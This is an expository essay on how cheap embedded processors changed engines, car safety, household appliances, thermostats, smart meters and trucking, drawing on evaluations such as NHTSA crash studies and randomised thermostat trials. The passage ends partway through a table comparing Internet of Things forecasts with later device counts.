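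Chips have become very cheap. In 1978 Chrysler tried out a microprocessor ignition system in 30,000 cars. The system had 1,024 bytes of permanent memory for its program. Texas Instruments' *TI introduces the world's smallest MCU* (2025) lists a complete microcontroller with 16 times as much memory at 20 cents each in orders of 1,000. The chip is about the size of a flake of black pepper.

IC Insights' *MCUs Sales to Reach Record-High Annual Revenues Through 2022* (2018) reports that the average price of a microcontroller fell 6.3% a year from 1997 to 2017, to little more than a quarter of its 1997 level. The average was $0.88 in 2012, and IC Insights expected it to fall to $0.55 by 2022. Instead, tight supplies pushed it up 10% to $0.64 in 2021, according to Design & Reuse, and TechInsights forecast $1.01 for 2025, above the 2012 average.

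The average price of chips can rise because customers buy better ones, so it is a poor guide to the cost of a given amount of computing. According to Semico Research figures in Electronics Sourcing (2018), the price of 32-bit microcontrollers, a more powerful type, fell from $2.65 in 2011 to $0.71 in 2017. That is a 73% fall, though these chips also varied in what they could do.

Bell and Gray (1997), in *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, estimated that the price of a given computing function fell by about 20% a year, or to roughly a tenth in ten years. They expected one-chip computers that cost almost nothing to appear in telephones, light switches and motors, and thought the only limit would be connecting them to the physical world. The Land Rover computer illustrates that limit. Its program and fuel tables took up 16 kilobytes, the same as the 20-cent chip's memory, but that chip has only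 six general-purpose pins, and the Land Rover's computer needed a 40-pin plug to connect to its sensors, valves and injectors.

Whether a processor is worth adding often depends on those other parts. Croll reports that fuel injection was still uncommon around 1980 because carburettors were much cheaper, even though injection worked better and suited computer control. Injectors remained expensive in the 1990s because manufacturers had to machine them very precisely so that each delivered the same amount of fuel.

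Engineering is the other large cost. Carmakers were spending about $1 billion a year on developing and adjusting engine and transmission control, according to the IEEE Control Systems Society's *Advanced Control Design for Automotive Powertrains* (2019). Spread over 80 to 90 million new vehicles a year, that is about $12 each. The cost per unit is much higher for a specialised machine. If a company spends $2 million on software for a machine and sells 200 of them, it must recover $10,000 on each, so the price of the chip hardly matters.

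### Where the gain stops

The engineer who designs a fuel controller decides that it will measure the oxygen in the exhaust and adjust the fuel to aim for an air-fuel ratio of 14.7 to 1. The program is limited to those choices. For example, a single sensor where the exhaust pipes meet measures the combined exhaust of several cylinders. If one cylinder runs rich and another lean, the average can stay on target while pollution rises, even though the controller is working as designed.

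Even when a controller measures the right thing, the machine's physical optimum limits how much it can improve performance. At any engine speed, one spark timing produces the greatest turning force. An earlier spark makes the burning gas push against a piston that is still rising, which can damage the engine, and a later one sends more of the energy out with the exhaust. Near the optimum, the loss grows roughly with the square of the timing error. If a worn mechanical system fires 10 degrees of crankshaft rotation away from the best moment and a simple electronic one fires 2 degrees away, the electronic system removes 96% of the avoidable loss (10² is 100 and 2² is 4), leaving only 4% for a perfect controller to recover.

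Even perfect timing leaves the engine below its thermodynamic limit. In the idealised cycle on which petrol engines are based, the share of heat that becomes useful work is

$$\eta = 1 - \frac{1}{r^{\gamma - 1}}$$

where *η* is the efficiency, *r* is the compression ratio (the cylinder's largest volume divided by its smallest) and *γ* is a property of the gas, about 1.4 for air. A compression ratio of 10 gives 60%. Real engines do considerably worse because of friction, heat lost through the cylinder walls and other departures from the ideal. Better control can reduce some of these losses, but no program can take an engine of that shape past 60%.

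According to Mines Paris, keeping the mixture within the converter's narrow band slightly lowers the engine's efficiency, because the mixture that gives the cleanest exhaust doesn't save the most fuel. Legislators and engineers have already chosen this compromise, and the controller carries it out.

Engineers can move some of these limits by redesigning the machine around its controller. A catalytic converter, for example, would be of little use on an engine that could not hold a steady ratio of air to fuel. Another example is the adjustable camshaft, which can change when the valves open while the engine is running. Cook and colleagues explain that this can save fuel and reduce emissions, but that it also disturbs the flow of air into the cylinders, so the driver feels the engine pull unevenly unless the computer compensates with the throttle. Like the factories that owners rearranged around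 small motors, these cases are much better evidence that the processor is important than a chip that does an old part's job slightly more accurately.

But each redesign needs new hardware and a lot of new work. A table with 20 engine speeds and 20 air pressures has 400 entries. Adding 10 camshaft positions raises that to 4,000, and engineers have to measure or estimate every entry for that particular engine. Processors get cheaper with each generation, but the IEEE Control Systems Society reports rising costs for engineering, adjustment and testing as engines gain sensors and moving parts. It also cites a survey in which the amount of code in a vehicle grew tenfold every eight years.

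Some machines stood to gain little from a processor. Croll concluded that insulating a home's loft, walls and windows saved energy far more cheaply than installing a computer to manage the heating. A controller can run a boiler at better times, but it doesn't stop heat escaping through the roof.

### Learned models on small chips

An engineer can write a controller's rules when someone can state how the measurement relates to what matters, as with oxygen and fuel. It is much harder to write a rule that uses readings from a motion sensor worn at the waist to tell whether someone is walking along a corridor or down stairs. A model can learn the difference from labelled recordings.

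Such a model can be very small. In *From Compression to Deployment*, Kızılateş (2026) used a desktop computer to train one on recordings from 30 people to recognise walking, climbing stairs, descending stairs, sitting, standing and lying down. The model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, occupy 566 bytes. It ran on a microcontroller, using about 300 of the chip's 512 bytes of working memory. The chip has no circuit for multiplication and at first took 54 seconds to process 2.56 seconds of movement. Replacing each of two mathematical functions with a stored table of 256 values cut this to 1.8 seconds, fast enough to keep up with the wearer.

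The installed version scored 0.918 on a measure of accuracy that gives each activity equal weight and has a maximum of 1. Five training runs that differed only in their random starting numbers averaged 0.853, with a standard deviation of 0.107, so another attempt at the same design could turn out noticeably worse. With the engine's proportional-integral rule, by contrast, the same constants always produce the same controller.

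Shrinking a model can leave its accuracy almost unchanged. In tests for *Deep Microcompression* (2026), reducing a network's weights from 148,242 bytes to 2,640 lowered its accuracy from 99.42% to 98.77%. Speed can be a bigger obstacle. Another version took 2.8 seconds for each calculation on an 8-bit chip, which is too slow to time a spark.

On a more capable chip, a learned model can control the machine directly. *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025) describes a drone whose neural network turns 15 measurements into commands for four motors. The network fits within 50 kilobytes of working memory and takes about 93 millionths of a second per calculation. The drone flew much as it had in simulation, but an external camera system tracked its position, so it would need another way to locate itself outside the laboratory.

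Manufacturers are now building AI accelerators into cheap microcontrollers. One from Texas Instruments has 32 kilobytes of working memory and costs less than $1 when bought by the thousand, according to Elektor's *TI Edge AI MCUs Reach Down to Cortex-M0+*. Texas Instruments' *TI's TinyEngine™ NPU unlocks edge AI acceleration in more embedded systems* (2026) lists uses such as detecting worn motor bearings and dangerous electrical arcs. In both, an AI model produces a useful warning from a signal that is hard to interpret with a simple threshold, which extends what the machine can measure.

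Most of these models stop learning before they reach the customer. Their weights usually sit in permanent memory, which the manufacturer writes once. The survey *What changes after deployment?* (2026) explains that learning on the device would need much more working memory, because the chip would have to hold the changing weights, the new data and the intermediate results at once. A small learned model therefore remains limited to a narrow task, unlike the general AI models that companies have begun to put into devices. If someone wearing Kızılateş's sensor gets on a bicycle, the chip will still classify the movement as one of its six activities. To add cycling, an engineer would have to record cyclists, retrain the model and install the new version.

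## What fifty years of computing did for cars with human drivers

Cars offer some of the best evidence of what embedded computing does, because police record most serious crashes and carmakers usually add a new device to a model in a particular year. Researchers can compare the last cars without the device with the first cars that have it. The results vary widely. Stability control cut fatal rollovers by more than half, while anti-lock brakes, which use much of the same hardware, barely changed the number of fatal crashes.

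### From one controller to a hundred

Carmakers began using microprocessors in the 1970s to time the spark, and later to control the fuel. Brakes came next. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015) reviews decades of evaluations by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and dates modern four-wheel anti-lock brakes to 1985, when they became standard on some BMW, Lincoln and Mercedes models. Frontal air bags spread in the 1990s. They need a trigger that can recognise a severe crash within a few hundredths of a second, and microcontrollers gradually took over this job from mechanical switches.

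Mercedes introduced electronic stability control in 1997, and US law required it on all new cars and light trucks by the 2012 model year. In 2016 carmakers pledged to offer automatic emergency braking on every new vehicle by 2025, and Ford Authority's *Automatic Emergency Braking Has Cut Rear-End Crashes In Half* (2025) reports that they kept the pledge. Lane keeping, which steers a drifting car back towards its lane, spread during the same period. Many carmakers also began sending new software to cars over the mobile network.

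Each of these functions traditionally had its own electronic control unit, a box with a processor that runs one part of the car. *How Software Is Eating the Car* (Charette, 2021) reports that only premium cars had 100 of these units around 2011. Ten years later, a BMW 7-series could have 150 or more, and even cheap cars were approaching 100.

Counts of lines of code are less reliable. Charette gives at least 100 million lines for premium cars around 2011 and over 150 million for a Ford F-150 pickup in 2021. McKinsey's *Rethinking car software and electronics architecture* gives about 10 million for some vehicles in 2010 and 150 million by 2016. The tenfold difference between the 2010 and 2011 figures suggests that the two sources counted different cars or different kinds of code.

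More code does not always mean more functions. Nico Hartmann, a vice president at the parts supplier ZF, told Charette that perhaps a third of a control unit's software used to be there to make sure the unit worked properly, and that the share was now often more than half. McKinsey's *Rewiring car electronics and software architecture for the ‘Roaring 2020s’* predicts that a few central computers will take over work from many separate control units, so the number of units could fall even as computing grows.

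The cost of software has also risen. Siemens, which sells design software to carmakers, cites a 2018 estimate that software made up 10% of the content of a large car, or about $1,220, and would reach 30%, or about $5,200, by 2030. By these figures, the car's total content would rise from about $12,200 to $17,300, and software would account for more than three-quarters of the increase. Manfred Broy, a software researcher at the Technical University of Munich, told IEEE Spectrum that a car's success now depends much more on its software than on its mechanical side. Software may explain why one car outsells another, but sales don't measure how much it has changed driving.

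### Exhaust and fuel

The clearest benefit of the engine computer was cleaner exhaust, because catalytic converters depend on its precise control of the fuel, as described earlier. The converter itself, unleaded petrol and laws that required carmakers to cut emissions also contributed.

Computing's effect on fuel use is harder to separate from that of other changes. New American cars and light trucks travel roughly twice as far on a gallon as those of the mid-1970s, but carmakers also improved gearboxes, tyres and body shapes, and they used some of the gains in engine efficiency for more power. A single device can save very little fuel. For example, a tyre-pressure monitor warns the driver about a soft tyre, which wastes fuel. Kahane reports an estimate that the monitor saves 9 gallons over a car's first eight years and 28 gallons over a light truck's.

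### Anti-lock brakes

When a driver brakes too hard, the wheels can lock, meaning they stop turning and slide. If the front wheels lock, the driver can't steer, and if the rear wheels lock, the car may spin. An anti-lock system measures each wheel's speed. When a wheel locks, the system releases its brake and reapplies it once the wheel is turning again, repeating this many times a second.

On the test track, cars with antilock brakes kept their steering and stopped in a shorter distance on most surfaces, especially wet ones. The main exception was gravel, where they needed 28% more distance to stop than with their wheels locked.

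The results on public roads were less impressive. Kahane describes a 2009 evaluation that compared car models before and after they gained anti-lock brakes, using crashes that the brakes should not affect to control for differences in how much people drove. Cars with the system had 6% fewer crashes of all kinds, and 17% fewer collisions with other vehicles in which their driver was at fault. But in an analysis of 38,251 fatal-crash records, the overall reduction was only 1%, with a confidence interval from a 2% increase to a 4% reduction. Fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists fell by 13%, while fatal crashes in which the car ran off the road rose by 9%.

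Researchers have not fully explained the rise. One early theory was that drivers felt the pedal vibrate and took their foot off it, so safety campaigners taught them to "stomp, stay, and steer". Studies from 2000 to 2002 found that the problem had eased, but it had not disappeared from the later data. Another possibility is that some drivers swerved in panic and, because the wheels no longer locked, the car could follow the swerve off the road instead of sliding straight ahead. Under either explanation, the controller could work as designed and still fail to save the driver, because the outcome also depended on how the driver used the pedal and steering wheel.

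### How stability control corrects a skid

Stability control works by comparing where the driver is steering with how the car is actually turning. Sensors measure the angle of the steering wheel, the speed of each road wheel, the sideways acceleration and the yaw rate, which is how fast the car is rotating about a vertical axis. If the tyres did not slip at all, the yaw rate that the driver wants would be approximately

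$$r = \frac{v\,\delta}{L}$$

where *v* is the car's speed, *δ* is the angle of the front wheels in radians and *L* is the distance between the front and rear axles. Real systems use a more detailed version that allows for slip.

Suppose a car with 2.7 metres between its axles enters a left-hand bend at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with the front wheels turned by 1.5 degrees, or 0.026 radians. The formula gives a turning rate of 0.19 radians per second, or about 11 degrees per second. If the sensor measures 18 degrees per second, the car is turning more sharply than the driver wants and its tail is starting to slide outwards, which engineers call oversteer.

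The computer then briefly brakes the right front wheel. This pulls backwards on the right side of the car and turns its nose to the right, against the spin. If the sensor instead measured 6 degrees per second, the car would be running wide (understeer), and the computer would typically brake the left rear wheel to pull the nose into the bend. It can also reduce engine power in either case.

Stability control can brake each wheel separately, which no driver could do with an ordinary brake pedal, because the pedal works all four brakes together. The system gave cars this new ability using mostly the valves and wheel sensors that anti-lock brakes already needed. It cannot create grip, however, so a car that enters an icy bend much too fast will still leave the road.

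The evaluations found a large reduction in fatal crashes. Kahane reports an analysis of 1994–2011 data on models that gained stability control. The control crashes were fatal collisions on dry roads in which another driver was at fault. Light trucks from the last three model years without the system had 857 fatal rollovers and 1,995 control crashes, a ratio of 0.43. Those from the first three years with it had 104 and 931, a ratio of 0.11. The risk of a fatal rollover was therefore 74% lower for light trucks with the system, and for cars it was 60% lower.

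Other fatal single-vehicle crashes, mostly collisions with trees, poles and similar objects, fell by 31% for cars and 45% for light trucks. Fatal multi-vehicle crashes in which the driver of the equipped vehicle was at fault fell by 16% for both. The analysis found no significant effect on collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, which rarely start with a skid.

One likely reason for the better result is that stability control can act on its own, whereas anti-lock brakes work only when the driver brakes.

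### Automatic braking and lane keeping

An automatic emergency brake uses radar, a camera or both to measure the distance to the vehicle ahead and how quickly the gap is closing. If a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted, it applies the brakes. The largest study of these systems comes from PARTS, a partnership between NHTSA and carmakers, with analysis by the non-profit MITRE. The study, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 US states.

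The researchers did not know how far each car had travelled, so they compared how often cars hit the vehicle in front with how often another vehicle hit them from behind. How often a car is hit from behind should reflect how much time it spends in traffic, and should not depend on its own automatic emergency braking. This method is common, but it will overstate the benefit if automatic braking sometimes stops a car so suddenly that the vehicle behind hits it.

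| Crash type and equipment | Reduction in all crashes studied | Reduction in fatal or serious crashes | Fatal or serious share among vehicles without the equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting the vehicle ahead, with automatic emergency braking | 49.1% | 41.8% | 1% |
| Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, with pedestrian emergency braking | 8.5% (injury crashes only) | 10.0% | 32% |
| Running off the road, with lane warning, keeping and centring | 4.4% | 12% | 5% |

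The last column, calculated from the study's crash counts, shows that emergency braking works best in a type of crash that seldom kills or seriously injures anyone. Collisions with pedestrians are much more likely to cause death or serious injury, but the equipment prevents far fewer of them. The estimates for the most serious crashes are also less certain. The confidence interval for pedestrian braking runs from 1.5% to 17.8%, and PARTS could not produce a stable estimate for deaths alone.

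Automatic emergency brakes are still improving. They prevented 45.5% of the relevant crashes in vehicles from model years 2015 to 2017, and 51.6% in those from 2021 to 2023. They were less effective in bad weather and with older drivers.

Lane systems had much smaller effects. A warning alone made no significant difference, and adding automatic steering correction reduced road-departure crashes by 5.3%. Drivers use lane keeping less than other assistance features, and PARTS had data only on the equipment each car left the factory with, so a system that its owner always leaves on might do better. Even so, Kahane reports that a far simpler change had an effect of the same size. When carmakers switched the rear turn signals on otherwise unchanged models from red to amber, other vehicles hit those cars from behind 5.3% less often while they were turning.

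### Computing's share of the lives saved

Kahane estimated how many more people would have died if American vehicles had kept the safety features of the 1950s. He started with the people who did die, looked up the equipment in their vehicles and removed it in his model one device at a time, newest first. His estimate for 2012 was 27,621 lives saved.

| Technology | Lives saved in 2012 | Share | What computing does |
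|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | 15,485 | 56% | Helps tighten some newer belts in a crash |
| Frontal air bags | 2,930 | 11% | Decides when to inflate the bag |
| Energy-absorbing steering columns | 2,407 | 9% | Nothing |
| Side-impact protection | 1,512 | 5% | Triggers the side air bags, but has no part in the beams and padding |
| Stability control | 1,362 | 5% | Detects the skid and controls the brakes |
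| All others, such as stronger door locks and child seats | 3,925 | 14% | Very little |

Air bags, side-impact protection and stability control account for about 21% of the total lives saved. Crediting computing with all of those lives is generous, because steel beams and padding saved some of them, and early air bags did not need a microcontroller. Stability control alone accounts for 5%. Over the whole period from 1960 to 2012, it accounts for about 6,200 of the 613,501 lives saved, or 1%.

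The credit Kahane gives each device depends on the order in which he removes them. In one of his examples, 1,000 drivers die in frontal crashes in cars from 1960. Better steering columns would save 121 of them, and belts another 369. Air bags, which prevent about 25% of the remaining 510 deaths, would save 129. If he had counted air bags first, and they were equally effective without belts, he would have credited them with about 250. The method therefore tends to give less credit to newer devices, including the electronic ones, though the total stays the same.

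The 2012 figures also miss most of the eventual benefit of stability control, because only about a fifth of the vehicles on the road had it then. If the benefit grew in proportion, a fully equipped fleet would save about 6,500 lives a year, which would put stability control second only to seat belts. That estimate is probably too high, because people drive newer vehicles more than older ones, so the equipped fifth covered more than a fifth of the distance. But it suggests that computing's share of the lives saved has grown considerably since 2012.

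Vehicle technology as a whole explains only about half of the improvement in road safety. Between 1960 and 2012, deaths per mile travelled among people in cars and light trucks fell by 81%. Kahane attributes a 56% reduction in risk to vehicle technology and a 57% reduction in the remaining risk to everything else, including motorways, emergency medicine, campaigns against drunk driving and a smaller proportion of young drivers.

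### Road deaths since 2014

Stability control spread through most of the American fleet after 2012, and emergency braking became common on new cars. The national road death rate did not clearly fall, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). It should have if these devices were the main influence on road deaths. The figures count deaths of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists as well as people in cars.

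| Year | Road deaths in the United States | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 32,744 | 1.08 |
| 2019 | 36,355 | 1.11 |
| 2021 | 43,230 | 1.38 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 36,640 | 1.10 |

Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles in 2025. Traffic deaths per mile were slightly higher than in 2014, and total deaths were 12% higher. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates 16,750 deaths in the first half of 2026, or 1.02 per 100 million miles, down from 1.05 in the same months of 2025.

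Changes in how people drove probably hid much of the benefit. Shepardson (2026), in *US traffic deaths fall in first half of 2026*, reports that experts attribute the rise in deaths during the pandemic to emptier roads, some drivers' belief that the police were less likely to stop them, and more people driving after drinking or taking drugs. The death rate rose much more in the United States than in other developed countries, many of which have similar cars, so a lack of electronics is unlikely to explain the rise.

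The national figures do not refute the studies of individual devices. Comparing similar vehicles with and without stability control measures its effect much better than a national total, which also depends on alcohol, speed and the number of people walking. Without these devices the death rate would almost certainly have been higher, but the gains were small enough for a few years of worse driving to cancel them out.

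### Recalls, shortages and repairs

Software is easy to copy, but its faults are copied with it, so one mistake can affect every car of a model. McKinsey linked the growing complexity of car software to serious quality problems and to recalls of millions of vehicles. Carmakers can now correct some faults over the mobile network, which spares the owner a trip to the garage, but they could also send a faulty update to many cars at once.

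The chip shortage of 2021 showed how dependent carmakers had become on chips. Charette reports that in January analysts expected the shortage to reduce production by 1.5 million vehicles, and that by May their forecast had risen to more than 4.1 million. The May figure is about 5% of a normal year's production. A missing chip can stop a factory from finishing a car even if its function is minor, so the lost production does not measure how much chips improve cars.

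Electronics also wear out. Many tyre-pressure monitors have a battery-powered sensor inside each tyre, and when the battery runs out, after 3 to 12 years, the owner has to replace the whole sensor. In a 2011 survey of 6,103 vehicles described by Kahane, those built from 2004 to 2007 with such sensors were 56% less likely to have a badly underinflated tyre than similar vehicles without a monitor. The benefit was considerably smaller for the older vehicles in that group, perhaps because some of their batteries had failed and the owners had not replaced the sensors.

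Driver-assistance systems create similar expenses. A small collision can damage a radar unit behind the bumper, and a mechanic may have to realign a camera after replacing a windscreen. Screens and phone connections can also distract drivers, which offsets some of the safety benefit of other electronics.

These costs have to be weighed against the cost of crashes. Shepardson cites a 2023 NHTSA study that put the annual cost to American society at $1.37 trillion, including lost quality of life. A device that prevented even 1% of that harm would be worth $13.7 billion a year, or about $860 for each of the roughly 16 million new vehicles that Americans buy annually. Stability control easily justifies its cost on this basis, but much of the software in a modern car has nothing to do with safety.

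### What changed about driving

A driver from 1975 could get into a new car today and, after a few minutes learning the controls, drive it to work. The car would be cleaner and safer, and would probably start more reliably on a cold morning. It would still carry a few people along the same kind of road, with one of them steering and watching the traffic.

Americans drove cars and light trucks 2,653 billion miles in 2012, up from 662 billion in 1960, but this growth began before cars had computers and owes much to rising incomes, new roads and the spread of suburbs. More women and more older people drive now, mainly because of social and demographic change. Following spoken directions and ordering a ride from a stranger are newer habits, but they depend mostly on smartphones, which people use as computers, and very little on the processors that run the car.

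By the standard set out at the start, computing has probably been narrowly transformative in one respect, the control of exhaust pollution. Returning today's traffic to carburettors would make city air much dirtier unless many cars were taken off the road. Electric cars could also keep the air clean, but they too need embedded computers to manage the motor and battery. Stability control is a weaker case. Without it, thousands more Americans would probably die each year, but people would go on driving much as they did before 1997.

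Computing in cars with human drivers has not reached the middle level, which requires changes across most of life. The car itself reached it when it allowed people to live far from their work. Fifty years of added processors have made that way of life cleaner and safer, but a blind person or a twelve-year-old still needs someone else to drive.

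## Appliances, meters and connected sensors

Household appliances, like cars, had changed daily life long before they contained computers. Processors later made them better at jobs they already did. From about 2010 manufacturers began connecting many of them to networks, and forecasters expected tens of billions of connected devices within ten years. There is less evidence on appliances than on cars because police reports don't record how well appliances work, but researchers have tested thermostats and electricity meters on a large scale.

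### What a controller adds to an appliance

A cheap rice cooker needs no processor. The pot stays near 100°C while it contains free water, then gets hotter once the rice has absorbed it. Slightly above 100°C, a piece of magnetic alloy beneath the pot loses its magnetism, which releases a spring that switches off the heater. Japanese manufacturers began adding microcontrollers around 1980. Their cookers can soak the rice first, adjust the heat for brown rice or a small portion, and finish at a set time. These make better rice, but the older switch had already freed the cook from watching the pot.

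The American company Bendix introduced an automatic washing machine in 1937. A motor slowly turned a set of cams that opened the valves and started the drum in the right order. A microcontroller can replace the cams. With suitable sensors, it can also weigh the clothes or check how cloudy the water is, so that the machine uses less water for a small or fairly clean load.

Refrigerators improved much more in their use of electricity. A typical new American refrigerator used about 1,800 kilowatt-hours a year in the mid-1970s and about 500 in the early 2000s, even though refrigerators had become bigger. Most of the saving came from better insulation, more efficient compressors and larger heat exchangers, which manufacturers adopted as California and then the federal government tightened their efficiency standards. Electronics helped a little, for example by running the defrosting heater only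 when frost had built up, but most compressors of the early 2000s still ran at a single speed and switched on and off.

The electronics are harder to separate from the motor in newer machines. Many refrigerators and washing machines now have brushless motors, which can change speed efficiently but cannot run without a circuit to switch the current between their coils. The better motor and its controller are a single improvement, like the catalytic converter and the engine computer. Here too, legal standards often gave manufacturers the reason to pay for it.

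### The hours that the first machines saved

In the mid-1940s the US Rural Electrification Administration timed farm women doing laundry with and without electrical equipment. One woman took about four hours to wash 38 pounds of clothes by hand and four and a half to iron them. With an electric washer, dryer and iron, and a new hot-water supply, she needed 41 minutes to wash and an hour and three-quarters to iron. The equipment, which predated the microcontroller by decades, saved her about six hours on one load.

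Total time spent on housework fell much less. In 1974 the sociologist Joann Vanek compared American time-use surveys and found that women without paid jobs spent about 52 hours a week on housework in the 1920s and 55 in the 1960s. Families owned more clothes, washed them more often and were less likely to have servants. The economist Valerie Ramey estimated in 2009 that prime-age women's weekly housework fell by about 6 hours between 1900 and 1965, and by another 12 hours by 2005. She estimated that prime-age men's weekly housework rose by 13 hours over the whole period.

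The fall of 12 hours coincided with the spread of microcontrollers, but they are an unlikely cause. Over the same period, more women took paid jobs, families became smaller and men did more of the work. A washing machine with a mechanical timer already ran unattended, so a better program could save its owner very little time. Although electric machines and piped water may well have been narrowly transformative for housework, the machines' electronic controllers were not. A household that went back to cams and magnetic switches would pay more for water and electricity but otherwise live much as it does now.

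### Thermostats that their owners override

A smart thermostat seems a better candidate, because heating and cooling use a lot of energy and people often heat empty houses. The owner can schedule temperatures for each day and change them from a phone. *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of one in California. In 2012 and 2013, recruiters signed up 1,385 households in places such as shopping malls and festivals. The researchers randomly chose about half to receive a free, professionally installed Honeywell thermostat, while the rest kept their existing ones. Over 18 months, the homes' meters supplied more than 16 million hourly readings of electricity use and almost 700,000 daily readings of gas use.

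Only 73% of the homes in the first group got the new thermostat, because some owners declined it and some heating systems were incompatible. Households that got it may have differed from those that did not, so the researchers compared the two groups as randomly assigned, then scaled up the difference to account for the homes in the first group that never got the thermostat.

Engineering estimates, which energy companies use to justify subsidies, predicted savings of 1.3% of electricity and 4.0% of gas for these homes. The experiment found a 0.09% fall in electricity use and a 1.70% rise in gas use, neither statistically different from zero. The standard error for gas implies a 95% confidence interval from a 2.2% saving to a 5.6% increase, which excludes the predicted 4.0% saving. The interval for electricity runs from a 3.9% saving to a 3.7% increase, so the predicted 1.3% saving is still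 possible.

Records from 372 of the new thermostats suggest a reason. Most owners programmed a schedule on the day of installation, and their typical settings were close to the US Department of Energy's advice. But they overrode the schedule an average of 1.7 times a day, usually to make the house warmer in winter or cooler in summer. They could do this from a phone, without going to the thermostat. Brandon and colleagues conclude that people's behaviour undid the savings, which engineers had calculated by assuming that people would use the thermostats exactly as intended. Households with economical schedules used 8% to 19% less gas than the control group, but the researchers warn that this doesn't show the schedules caused the difference, since those households may have been thrifty already. They also could not see the control group's settings, so they don't know how often people with ordinary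 thermostats turned up the heating.

Manufacturers report larger savings. In 2019 Nest's website advertised savings of 10% to 12% on heating and 15% on cooling, and a white paper from Google Nest (2024) summarises several independent studies that compared energy bills before and after installation. The advertised percentages apply only to heating and cooling, so the savings would be a smaller share of a home's total energy use. People who buy a smart thermostat may also be saving energy in other ways. The more careful of the earlier studies that Brandon and colleagues review found savings of roughly 1% to 6%.

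*Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* (Blonz, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in Ontario, where most households pay more for electricity at busy times of day. The researchers worked with the thermostat manufacturer Ecobee, which in August 2019 invited a random group of existing customers to turn on a new feature. The feature cools the house before the expensive hours and then lets it get 1 to 4 degrees Fahrenheit warmer than the owner's usual setting. The researchers compared 1,319 thermostats whose owners received the invitation with 814 whose owners did not.

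The thermostat feature cut the air conditioner's running time between 11 am and 5 pm by about 44 minutes, or 88%. On average, it moved the indoor temperature only 0.20 to 0.25 degrees further from what the household preferred, and people seldom overrode it. Each household saved only 22 to 29 Canadian cents a day, but the benefit to the electricity system is easier to see. Blonz and colleagues estimate that giving thermostats to 100,000 Ontario homes would reduce late-afternoon demand by 8 to 11 megawatts, about a quarter of the capacity of a small power station built for peak hours.

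The results of the two experiments are compatible. The Californians paid the same price at every hour and had to keep choosing to be less comfortable. In Ontario, software made that choice for households when electricity cost most, and most people hardly noticed. In an earlier randomised trial, reported in *Empowering Consumers Through Data and Smart Technology*, smart thermostats also cut peak-hour use, by up to 48%, but households moved much of that use to other times. Moving use away from peak hours can make electricity cheaper to supply without saving much energy.

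### Smart meters

Ontario can charge by the hour only because its meters record when each home uses electricity as well as how much. Great Britain had 41 million smart and advanced meters in homes and small businesses at the end of 2025, over two-thirds of eligible meters, according to the UK government's *Smart metering roll-out evaluation plan*. Households are offered a display of their energy use, which the government hoped would encourage them to use less.

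The UK government's *Monitoring smart meter energy savings using the National Energy Efficiency Data-Framework* (2024) measured whether smart meters reduced household energy use. It grouped homes that received smart meters between 2015 and 2018 by installation year and energy supplier, which gave 20 groups for electricity and 22 for gas, and took 10,000 homes from each group. It then compared the change in each group's energy use, from the year before installation to the year after, with the change in similar homes that still had traditional meters.

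Every group saved energy. The median saving in the first year was 2.5% for electricity and 2.0% for gas, slightly below the 3.0% and 2.2% the government had predicted. The electricity saving lasted for at least three years, but some of the gas savings faded. However, meters were not assigned at random, and households that accepted one early may have been more interested in cutting their bills. The analysis also left out the roughly 20% of homes that changed supplier.

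The National Audit Office's *Update on the rollout of smart meters* (2023) put the saving from a smart meter at about £56 a year for a typical household in March 2023. The government estimated in 2019 that the programme would bring benefits of £19.5 billion by 2034, or £6 billion after costs. At the time of the audit, about three million of the 32.4 million installed meters were not working in smart mode and did no more than a traditional meter.

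The meters may eventually matter more for the prices they make possible than for the savings. Wind and solar power vary by the hour, and a supplier can't reward people for using electricity on a windy night if someone reads the meter only once every three months. A saving of 2.5% does not show that the meters are narrowly transformative in electricity supply, but there will be a good case that they are if power grids come to depend on hourly prices.

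### Trucks that report where they are

Businesses can gain more from connected sensors than households can, because an idle truck costs far more than an overheated bedroom. In the 1990s American trucking companies began to install on-board computers that sent each truck's position to a dispatcher. The dispatcher could then send trucks to nearby loads, so they spent less time empty or parked.

The economist Thomas Hubbard estimated in 2003 that advanced on-board computers had raised capacity utilisation (how fully trucks were used) by 13% in the trucks that had them in 1997. Most trucks lacked them, so the gain for the whole industry was about 3%. The effect was larger than in 1992, which suggests that companies needed time to learn to use the information, and it was concentrated in certain kinds of haul. Companies with the most to gain may have bought the computers first, so the remaining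 trucks might not have gained as much.

As with Weiser's badges, the benefit came from letting someone else know where things were. The computer did not make the truck any faster or more economical. The gain was large for such a narrow capability, but it depended on having expensive equipment standing idle and a person able to send it somewhere useful, and few household devices offer either.

### Fifty billion devices by 2020

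Forecasters in the early 2010s expected connected devices to multiply much faster than they did. IEEE Spectrum's *Popular Internet of Things Forecast of 50 Billion Devices by 2020* (2016) traces the best-known figure to a 2010 presentation by Hans Vestberg, then head of the telecoms company Ericsson. Dave Evans of the network equipment maker Cisco repeated it a year later. RCR Wireless' *Reality Check* (2016) lists a higher forecast of 75 billion from Morgan Stanley, and IBM had predicted a trillion devices by 2015.

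IoT Analytics' *State of the IoT 2020* (2020) put the actual number of connected devices in 2020 at 21.7 billion, of which 10 billion were phones, computers and similar devices and 11.7 billion belonged to the Internet of Things. The table compares each forecast with the matching total.

| Forecast for 2020 | Devices expected (billions) | Includes phones and computers | Later count (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
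| Ericsson, 2010 | 50 | Yes | 21.7 |
| Cisco (Evans), 2011 | 50 | Yes | 21.7 |
| IDC, 2014 | 28.1 | No | 11.7 |
| Gartner, reported in 2016 | 20.8 | No | 11.7 |
| Cisco, 2016 | 26.3 | Yes | 21.7 |

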